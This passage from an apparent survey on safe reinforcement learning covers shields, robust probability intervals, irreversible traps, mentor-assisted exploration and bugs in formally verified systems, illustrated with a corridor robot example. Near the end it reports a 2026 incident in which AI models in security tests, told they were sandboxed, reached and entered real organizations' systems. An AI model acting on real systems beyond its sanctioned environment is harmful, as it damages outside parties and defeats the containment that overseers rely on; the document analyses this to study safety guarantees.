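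The reported average reduction in violations with SPICE, compared with CSC-MBPO, is 73%. This is a geometric mean of the ratios for each problem, so the huge differences on mountain car and the first obstacle course raise it considerably. Over all ten problems, SPICE had 4,607 violations and CSC-MBPO had 8,181, a reduction of 44%. SPICE was a clear improvement on earlier methods that learned without a given model, and its rewards were usually close to theirs. But more than a thousand violations on a single task would be unacceptable for a real car.

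### Intervals around learned probabilities

A designer who relies on a learned model needs to know how large its errors could be after a given number of observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each learned probability with an interval and computes a shield that is safe for every value in these intervals.

Suppose the floor of cell 1 is slippery, so that R leads to cell 2 on most tries and to the pit on others. After 100 tries of R in cell 1 without a fall, the obvious estimate of the fall probability is 0. A Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way of measuring the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a more cautious answer. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the fall probability p for which 100 tries without a fall would still have a 2.5% chance of happening. (The other 2.5% is for errors at the lower end.)

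(1 − p)^100 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

So after 100 tries without a fall, the fall probability could still be 3.6%. On a floor that bad, the robot would have a 97.5% chance of falling at least once in the next 100 visits. The limit shrinks slowly as the number of tries grows:

| Tries without a fall | Highest fall probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
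| 20,000 | 0.018% |

These limits each apply to a single transition. A shield relies on all its intervals at once, so each interval needs a higher confidence level. Five cells and two actions allow up to 5 · 2 · 5 = 50 transitions. For 95% confidence in all 50 intervals together, the permitted error for each is 0.05/50 = 0.001, which raises the limit to 7.3% after 100 tries without a fall.

### A risk budget for the whole run

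The intervals turn the MDP into a robust MDP, in which an imaginary adversary picks the least favorable probabilities that the intervals allow. The shield uses an upper bound β(s) on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s if the robot acts as safely as possible. In unsafe states, β is 1. In every other state, there must be an action for which the expected value of β after one step is no higher than β(s), whichever probabilities the adversary picks. This is the earlier rule for upper bounds on loops, with an adversary added.

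For the slippery corridor with a fall probability of at most 0.036, β is 0 in cells 2, 3 and 4, since the robot can stay there forever. In cell 1 it is 0.036, because the robot can step back once and never return.

The designer also sets a limit on the probability of a fall over the whole run, and the shield updates this limit after every step. The shield allows a choice only if the worst-case expected value of the new limit is no larger than the current limit and the new limit in each possible next state is at least β.

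Suppose the limit is 0.05. The robot may go left from cell 2, since cell 1 needs a budget of only 0.036. If v is the budget it will have after stepping back to cell 2, then

0.036 · 1 + 0.964 · v ≤ 0.05

so v is at most about 0.014. This is not enough for another certain visit. The shield can still let the robot go left with a probability of about 40%, because 0.4 · 0.036 is about 0.014. If the robot uses this option, the budget is spent, and it has to stay in cells 2, 3 and 4 from then on.

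Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit if the true probabilities lie in their intervals. They also prove that, with the smallest possible β, the best shielded policy achieves at least as much reward as any policy that is safe for all values in the intervals. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink and the best shielded policy approaches the best safe one.

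### Transitions that nobody has seen

The upper end of the interval never reaches 0, however many tries end without a fall. This matters most for a robot that runs forever, since any constant chance of a fall on each visit makes an eventual fall certain. To rule out a transition completely, the designer needs information that the samples cannot provide.

One option is to know the graph of the environment, which shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The other is to know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If this minimum is 0.01, then 368 tries that all lead to cell 2 exclude any other result at 95% confidence. If it is 0.1, 36 tries are enough. In the original corridor, each action always has the same result, so the minimum is 1 and one try is enough, but in World B that try drops the robot into the pit.

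In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tried every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. They used a simulator that could start in any state, so the dangerous actions harmed nothing. They note that the data could also come from earlier runs of the system, but then someone has already taken the risk. A simulator also has to represent the danger correctly. 20,000 samples from a simulator of World A would make a designer very confident that R in cell 1 is safe, even if it is dangerous in the real environment.

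The simulator only has to cover what matters for safety. One test problem involved sending data packets to a buffer, where sending them fast tends to raise a danger level. The full problem had 44,440 possible observations, but the buffer's contents did not affect safety, so a model with 2,222 states was enough for the shield.

The experiments covered two versions each of this problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with shields built on point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact. The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate sample sizes they frequently missed the required level of safety. This can happen because an action with a 5% chance of disaster has a 60% chance of causing none in ten tries, in which case the point estimate of its risk is zero.

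The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them. With few samples, they reduced the reward considerably, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. As the number of samples increased, the rewards came close to those of a shield with exact probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. By the formula above, 15 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation probability of up to 22%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of the shields' safety than the measurements are.

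### What each method needs to know in advance

Other designs from 2026 assume different prior knowledge. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) assumes that the graph is known and estimates the probabilities while the robot learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relies on a backup controller that can bring the system back to a safe region. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes one method with three modes for different amounts of knowledge.

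| Method | What the designer must know or supply | When the safety guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| μ-learning | A list of proved models that includes an accurate one | At the first step |
| SPICE | The unsafe states | In the second round, if the learned model is accurate, and only within the planning horizon |
| Robust shields | The graph or a minimum probability, and samples of every action in every state | At the first step after sampling |
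| Adaptive shields | The graph | No guarantee for training as a whole |
| Recovery shields with Gaussian processes | A backup controller, a region it never leaves, and smooth dynamics | When the learned model's error estimates are reliable |
| RECREG, exact mode | All transition probabilities | At the first step |
| RECREG, model-based mode | The states, the actions and a sufficient lookahead | After enough visits to every action in every state |
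| RECREG, model-free mode | The same | When its risk estimates have converged |

The adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues don't need a simulator that can start from any state. The program counts transitions as the robot learns, and by default it recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally allows an action if the system can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. In the corridor, the designer could tell from the graph alone which world the robot is in. The method is more useful for a slippery floor, where the designer knows that the robot may fall but not how often.

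At first, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, and a strict shield would stop the robot from collecting the data that could narrow them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore did not apply the shield to random exploration steps, which made up 5% of all steps. When they applied it to these steps too, the learner tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

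Reading the intervals cautiously did not always lead to safer policies. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the learner first found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed that route's intervals. Routes it had rarely tried kept wide intervals and looked worse, even if they were safer, so the shield kept the aircraft on the familiar route. Shields that assumed the most favorable values in the intervals let the learner explore other routes.

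In another of their tests, the learner chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, while the other gave more reward but had a chance of an accident at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40% of runs. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. SPICE has the same weakness, since it also checks only a limited number of steps.

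The recovery shield of Goodall and Belardinelli extends safety beyond such a horizon using a backup controller. The designer supplies this controller and a region that the system never leaves, and in which it stays safe, while the controller is in charge. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner took that action once and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the system is very likely to remain safe and return to the region within a fixed number of steps.

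The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both the next state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Its predictions are usually less certain far from the data. The theorem assumes that the true dynamics change smoothly, that disturbances have known limits, and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. A smooth model can miss a sudden change, such as the one from a firm floor to a sloping one in the corridor.

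The shield computes the uncertainty with formulas because simulation would be too slow. To confirm a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 with 99% confidence, each decision would need about 460,000 simulated runs without a failure. (Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, which is the number for a risk of 1 in 10,000.)

At the end of training, the shielded learners had no safety violations in any of the ten test environments, while CPO had violations in eight. But training begins with random experience, and Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations until the model is accurate enough. The result also depends on the backup controller. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learner never controlled it.

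RECREG learns its backup policy, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. It trains one policy to collect reward and another, the backup, to avoid unsafe states. It blocks an action if the risk would be too high even if the backup policy took over afterwards. It can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An extra component of the state keeps track of such rules, much as the flag in the corridor program recorded whether the robot had ever fallen.

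Only the exact mode of RECREG is safe from the start of training, because only there does the program know the transition probabilities. The model-based mode estimates them from counts. For a lookahead of H steps and an error allowance ε, its guarantee requires each action in each state to have occurred a number of times proportional to

(H/ε)² · S · log(A · S/δ)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the permitted chance that the estimates are too inaccurate. For the corridor, with a lookahead of two steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about a million, apart from a constant factor. The robot would have to take L in cell 1, which leads into the pit in both worlds, about a million times before the guarantee applied.

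## What no learner can guarantee in an unknown environment

A guarantee that begins only after the learner has stepped into a pit a million times is of little use. The corridor is small enough to show the best any learner can do at avoiding those steps.

### Two worlds with the same history

A learner may use a table or a neural network, store its whole history, make random choices and compute for any length of time between steps. For any such learner, let p be the probability that it ever moves the robot into cell 1.

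Worlds A and B respond identically to every action in cells 2, 3 and 4. Until the robot acts from cell 1, the learner therefore observes the same cells and rewards in both worlds and chooses its actions with the same probabilities, so p is the same in both.

In World B, both actions in cell 1 lead to the pit, so the robot falls with probability p. In World A, no run earns a discounted total above 5.26, and a run that never enters cell 1 earns at most 1.8. The expected total in World A is therefore at most

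5.26 · p + 1.8 · (1 − p) = 1.8 + 3.46 · p

If the chance of a fall must stay below 5% in both worlds, p must be below 0.05, and the learner earns less than 1.98 in World A, well under half of what is possible there. A learner that earns 90% of the best total in World A needs a p of about 0.85 or more, so it falls in World B at least about 85% of the time.

The argument depends on the premise that nothing the robot observes before it acts from cell 1 distinguishes the two worlds. Suppose instead that a camera lets the robot inspect the floor from cell 2 and is right 99% of the time in both worlds. A robot that enters cell 1 only when the camera reports a firm floor falls with probability 0.01 in World B and earns about 5.23 in World A.

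A better proof cannot replace the camera, because no program has both a chance of a fall below 5% in each world and an expected total of 2 or more in World A, so no sound logic can prove that one does. Hoare logic can still establish the value of p for a particular program, such as p = 0 for a robot with World B's shield, but for any given program p is the same in both worlds.

More time does not help either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with a similar pair of environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The paper measures regret, the amount by which a learner's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step tends to 0. No algorithm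 can achieve this in both environments.

The same is true of the corridor. In the long run, moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns 0.5 per step in World A, and staying in cell 4 earns 0.2 per step in either world. A learner that enters cell 1 with probability p loses at least 0.3 · (1 − p) per step in World A and 0.2 · p per step in World B. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at p = 0.6, where the learner still loses at least 0.12 per step in each world, however long the run lasts.

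### Learners that must do well everywhere

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result about a far larger class of environments than the corridor pair, which may seem contrived. The class contains every environment whose response probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments never restart, and they need not be Markov decision processes.

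The result concerns asymptotically optimal agents. At each step, the gap is the difference in expected discounted reward between the best policy from the current position and the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time tends to 0.

Both definitions compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. A robot in the pit earns no reward, but neither does the best policy from there, so the gap is 0 and the robot counts as optimal. This makes the requirement much weaker than low regret.

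Even so, it is enough to make the corridor robot fall. If the robot stays out of cell 1 forever in World A, the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes, because from cell 4 the best policy is worth 4.26 and staying there is worth only 2. A strongly asymptotically optimal learner must therefore enter cell 1 with probability 1 in World A. By the two-worlds argument, it also does so in World B, where it falls.

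For the general theorem, Cohen and colleagues scale values so that receiving the largest possible reward at every step forever has value 1. They assume the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. World A meets this assumption because its best value on this scale is about 0.53.

The main step is a "try everything" lemma. In any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable way of behaving for a fixed number of steps, and will do so infinitely often.

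The proof again uses a twin environment, but this time the unseen difference is a reward rather than the corridor's pit. Suppose the agent goes left exactly five times in a situation that keeps recurring. The twin matches the true environment until the agent goes left there a sixth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The twin is computable, so the agent must do well in it too. But the agent never goes left a sixth time, so it sees the same history in both environments. Each time the situation recurs in the twin, going left would achieve a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. This contradicts the agent's optimality in the twin.

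The theorem follows from the lemma. An event remains accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed behavior would cause the event with probability at least ε. The lemma implies that the agent tries that behavior infinitely often. The probability that the event has not happened after n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its destruction, a state Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents.

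This applies even in World A, where the robot could shuttle safely forever. The robot can reach the pit from any cell by taking four steps to the left, so the pit stays accessible until the robot falls in. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot therefore falls in with probability 1.

How much this matters for real learners depends on whether anyone needs them to be optimal in every computable environment. The corridor's ε-greedy program is not optimal in all of them, because it can miss effects that appear only at rare moments. An idealized Bayesian agent is not either, because it may decide that further exploration is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns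 probability 102/103 to the action never giving a reward, and it stops trying.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a Bayesian robot that knows it is in World A or World B, for the same reason. If the robot gives World A a probability of q, going left is worth 5.26 · q + (1 − q) and going right is worth 1.8, so it goes left if q is above 19%. If the penalty for a fall is 100, it goes left only if q is above 96%. Nothing it sees in cells 2, 3 and 4 changes q, so its initial belief determines whether it takes the risk.

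The theorem also does not specify when the destruction happens, and it could come after a long and useful life. The result is best read as a warning about the goal set for the learner. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration researchers need to decide what they are trying to achieve, because the familiar standards of optimality are unsuitable.

### The assumption that every mistake is reversible

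Most theorems about exploration avoid these problems by assuming ergodicity. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard definition for a Markov chain, which describes how the state changes under a fixed policy. The chain is ergodic if it can reach every state from every other and does not get trapped in a cycle. For an MDP, the usual requirement is that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain informally that any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". Zhang's convergence theorem for Q-learning needed an assumption of this kind.

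Cohen and colleagues argue that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot recover by itself. They compare ergodicity with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms designed for such noise often fail only slightly when the real noise differs, but an algorithm designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible.

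The assumption also hides how many mistakes a guarantee requires. R-max, the method that treats untried actions as the best possible, has a proof that it learns near-optimal behavior in a reasonable time. As Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, describe it, R-max considers an action in a state known only after trying it about

(4 · S · T · R / ε)³

times, where S is the number of states, T the number of steps a good policy needs to show its worth, R the largest reward and ε the permitted error. For five cells, ten steps, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, this is eight billion tries, and L in cell 1 is among the actions to try.

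Other theorems allow traps but measure loss differently. In episodic learning, either someone resets the environment at regular intervals, or the analysis compares the learner in each episode with the best policy available from the state where the previous episode ended. Under the second rule, a trap adds to the learner's measured loss only in the episode when the learner enters it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter if they must handle sufficiently general environments.

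Ergodicity is a reasonable assumption for a video game or a simulator, and designers can sometimes make it true elsewhere. With a net over the pit and a ladder back to cell 2, the corridor robot would risk only one harmless fall to find out which world it is in. Cohen and colleagues compare this with parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

### Going only where return is possible

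If nothing protects the robot from a harmful action, it needs some evidence about an action before taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel represent this evidence as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if the robot can return to its starting point with probability at least δ when someone recalls it.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.95 to being in World A, moves left, and receives the recall in cell 1. Only R can bring it back, and R works in World A but fails in World B, so the robot returns with probability 0.95. The move left is therefore safe at level 0.9 but not at level 0.99.

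The return plan must be a single policy that does not depend on knowing the true environment. Suppose the way home is up in one version of a maze and left in another. Both versions have a way home, but a robot that does not know which version it is in may choose wrongly.

Averaging the versions into one model is also unsafe. Suppose there are two equally likely versions, and a door always opens when pushed in one and never opens in the other. In the averaged model, each push succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out, but its real chance is one half.

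Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the versions disagree. In the corridor example, the penalty for R in cell 1 is 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095, so the method puts the robot's chance of return at only 0.855 and forbids the move even at a level of 0.9. Any policy that meets the stricter condition is still δ-safe, but the condition also rules out some safe exploration.

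In experiments that included simulated Martian terrain, Moldovan and Abbeel's method explored better than the classical methods, which got stuck. However, the guarantee is only as good as the initial belief. They stress that this belief must link different states, so that the robot can learn about an action before trying it.

### Assuming that similar states behave alike

Learners usually gain safety knowledge by treating some state-action pairs as similar. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that its own method and several earlier ones all do this.

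*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) makes the assumption precise for environments without randomness. If the robot takes the same action in two states at distance d, the resulting states are at most K · d apart, and the designer must know the constant K. The robot also starts with a set of safe states among which it knows how to move. It takes an action only if it can return to that set from every resulting state that K permits. Under these assumptions, the robot is certain to stay safe.

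In the corridor, the constant K determines whether the robot may enter cell 1. Let distance be the difference between cell numbers, and count only moves that start outside the pit. In World A, K is 1. The robot has seen R lead from cell 2 to cell 3, so R from cell 1 must end within one cell of cell 3. That excludes the pit, so the robot may enter cell 1. In World B, R leads from cell 1 to cell 0 but from cell 2 to cell 3, so K is 3. R from cell 1 could then end anywhere, including the pit, so the robot stays out of cell 1.

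A designer who knows that K is 1 therefore already knows that the floor is firm. A designer who sets K to 3 as a precaution gets a robot that is safe in both worlds but never collects the reward in cell 1. Bıyık and colleagues consider the assumption mild and say that most domains satisfy it. This is plausible for a drone in open air, but in many other places the danger is an edge where behavior changes suddenly.

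*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) instead assumes regularity in the safety of states and actions. It proves that its algorithm explores everything it can reach safely, without taking unsafe actions or getting stuck.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, rely on the laws of motion being the same everywhere. They first train a policy in simulation only to avoid failures such as a drone crash. A second policy then learns to reach new places, and the first takes over when the risk gets too high. In simulated tests this kept mistakes to a minimum. They offer no theorem, because one would need strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

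### Learning from someone who knows the floor

A learner can also gather evidence by watching an advisor who already knows how to act. In Kosoy's method, the learner can delegate any step to the advisor, who acts in its place. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor would behave there. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis.

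In the corridor, the robot would otherwise go left from cell 2, but it delegates the choice because an advisor in World B would never go left there. If the advisor goes left, the robot can rule out World B. The advisor's choice serves the same purpose as the camera because it differs between the worlds before the robot has risked anything.

If the advisor goes right, the evidence is weaker. Suppose that in World A the advisor goes left from cell 2 one time in ten, and that the robot initially assigns equal probability to both worlds. If the robot delegates 28 times in cell 2 and the advisor never goes left, the probability it assigns to World A falls below 5%.

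Kosoy proves that the average loss tends to 0 as the learner plans further ahead, and that delegations become rare relative to the planning horizon. If the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the number of delegations grows by a factor of 10. The result requires the list to be finite and to contain the true environment, and the bounds grow roughly as the list's length to the power 1.5.

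Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for all computable environments, which no finite list can cover. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control tends to 0. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

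In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, an approximation of Mentee did better than its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

In this scheme, Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap because it has generalized badly, and Cohen and colleagues say that they do not guarantee the agent's overall safety.

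### Pessimism about the untried

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this gap with an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case across these models.

Suppose the corridor robot gives World A a probability of 0.8. If the worlds it considers must cover at least 95% of the probability, it has to consider both. Going left is then worth only 1 in the worst case and going right is worth 1.8, so it goes right. If the worlds need to cover only 70%, it considers World A alone and goes left.

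Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. As with Mentee, its performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to 0.

The safety theorem is unusual because the designer does not have to define what counts as a disaster. For any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. If the mentor falls into the pit once, the theorem no longer protects the robot from doing the same.

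Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealization that no computer could run in general, and the true environment must be among its models. They have it learn from a mentor's actions instead of relying on a supervisor to step in, because a person may never cause a complicated disaster by accident and yet fail to recognize the steps that lead an agent to one.

### How often the learner has to ask

A mentor's time is limited, so the number of questions matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if an agent asks on a shrinking fraction of steps, there are problems in which it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

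The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. Knowing the safe action in one section gives the agent no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked in only 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If a wrong choice causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

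The result changes if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern from a known class simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can then follow its best guess in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the planned number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks tend to 0.

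That work left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. Their agent starts without knowledge of the environment, may face infinitely many states, and never gets a reset. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so the loss includes all the reward the agent misses by falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. The average loss per step still tends to 0, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

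The mentor does not have to be optimal, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. If the mentor does not know the corridor floor and always goes right, the robot learns to earn 1.8 in both worlds, which satisfies the guarantee.

The number of questions can also stay high for a very long time. If describing the situation takes n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving aside constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. A camera image takes thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear for large n and say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

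It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which means recognizing every unfamiliar situation as unfamiliar. They call this a major open problem. A robot whose sensors cannot distinguish a sloping floor from a firm one would have no reason to ask.

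## Assumptions that a proof leaves unchecked

A designer can prove that the corridor robot stays in cells 1 to 4 and still build a robot that harms someone. Suppose cell 4 is in front of a fire door. With World B's shield, the robot walks to cell 4, collects a reward of 0.2 on every step and blocks the door for as long as it runs. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the robot stays in the safe set, and the designer forgot the door when choosing that set.

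In the paper that introduced REVEL, whose shield improves during training, Anderson and colleagues warn that a user who misdescribes the environment or the safety property may wrongly believe that the system is guaranteed to be safe. Correct specifications are hard to write, so inexpert users may make this mistake.

Experts also omit requirements from specifications. IronFleet is a library that keeps copies of a program synchronized across several servers, and its developers verified it partly with Hoare logic. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so IronFleet's code discards the duplicate. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) disabled this feature by changing seven lines. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once.

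IronFleet's developers replied that they had known their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on the requirement, but the proof is valid either way.

The team also built a tool that looks for such omissions by disabling parts of the code at random and rerunning the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may lack a requirement. The tool would not help with the fire door, since the corridor program has no code for keeping the door clear.

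### Readings and true positions

World A's shield replaces L with R when s is 1, where s is the robot's true cell. A real robot has only a sensor reading. Suppose the sensor reports cell 2 on 1% of the robot's visits to cell 1. A robot that has learned to go left from cell 2 then goes left from cell 1, and the shield does not replace the action. Over 100 visits, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

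If the reading is never more than one cell off, the designer can repair the proof. The shield must then block L whenever the robot could be in cell 1, including whenever the sensor reports cell 2. The robot then cannot fall, but it steps left from cell 2 only when the sensor wrongly reports cell 3, so it hardly ever collects the reward in cell 1. The repaired proof also adds the assumption that the sensor is never more than one cell off.

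Fulton and Platzer point out that modelers often assume perfect sensing and actuation, meaning that the program receives the exact state and the motors carry out its commands exactly. Their library of model changes includes a disturbance term meant for errors in sensing and actuation.

The same problem occurs in programs that don't control robots. Verdi, another verified system for keeping servers in agreement, regularly saves a snapshot of its state to disk. If a restarted server couldn't open the snapshot, it proceeded as if none existed. But opening a file can also fail temporarily, for example because too many files are open. Fonseca and colleagues produced a case in which a restarted server answered as if none of its earlier operations had taken place. Verdi's verified code relied on receiving the true saved state, but the unverified recovery code gave it an empty one.

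### Exact numbers and punctual decisions

Most of the proofs about learners treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. The following loop shows how much this can matter:

```
t := 0
while t ≠ 1 do
    t := t + 0.1
```

A loop that starts with t at 0 and adds 0.1 on each pass until t equals 1 stops after ten passes if the numbers are exact. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, t is 0.9999999999999999 after ten passes and 1.0999999999999999 after eleven, so t never equals 1 and the loop never ends. As Hoare proposed for overflow, a proof can use axioms that describe the machine's rounding, but this makes the proof longer and harder.

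Proofs also assume that decisions come on time. The braking car from the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and may accelerate if the obstacle is more than 42.8 m away, provided it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. If it starts accelerating 42.9 m from the obstacle and its computer is busy, so that the next decision comes after 0.3 seconds, the car covers 6.1 m and reaches 20.6 m/s before it can brake. It then needs 42.4 m to stop but has 36.8 m left, so it hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s.

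Even a verified check may be implemented through unverified steps. In the experiments with μ-learning, which chooses among several proved models, software generated the monitors from the models in C, and Fulton and Platzer then translated them into Python by hand. An error in that translation could have allowed an unsafe action without invalidating any theorem. Their simulator also advanced in discrete time steps, whereas the proofs concern continuous motion. They note that a verified compilation pipeline would remove both sources of doubt, and that they used Python for convenience.

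### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

To measure how often such assumptions fail, Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and a third verified system, Chapar, which stores data on several servers. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed because it expected every request to arrive in one piece. |
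| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted false programs after the prover had crashed. |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a request to take effect twice. |
| The protocols by which servers reach agreement | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Several came from false assumptions about the network. For instance, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data.

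The build tool's bug is the most alarming, because it meant that no reported success guaranteed a valid proof. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that number was zero, so the tool reported success, even for a program that asserted "false". This could easily happen in practice, since IronFleet's installation files included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

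The second specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that if one user sees a message announcing a photo, the photo is there too. Instead, it checked for the message, which was always there when the program reached that line.

The zero in the table is evidence that verification helps, because agreement protocols are hard to implement and the team searched specifically for protocol bugs. In four widely used unverified systems, developers had confirmed 12 such bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing totals, because the verified systems are research prototypes with far fewer features. A plausible reason for the difference, they suggest, is that a verified component can violate a proved property only if its code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it.

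The bugs were also concentrated in the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything assumed correct in the proofs. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its connecting code.

### A simulation connected to the internet

A proof about a simulator also assumes that the program's actions stay inside it. This assumption failed in 2026 in security tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on its Claude models. The tests show the effect of a false precondition, although nobody had written a Hoare proof for them.

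*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes tests in which a model had to find hidden information in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment, and models entered the real systems of three organizations.

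In a Hoare triple for the tests, the precondition would be that no action can reach a real system. Given that precondition, it is trivial to prove that the tests harm no outside system, whatever the model does, but the proof gives no guarantee if the precondition is false.

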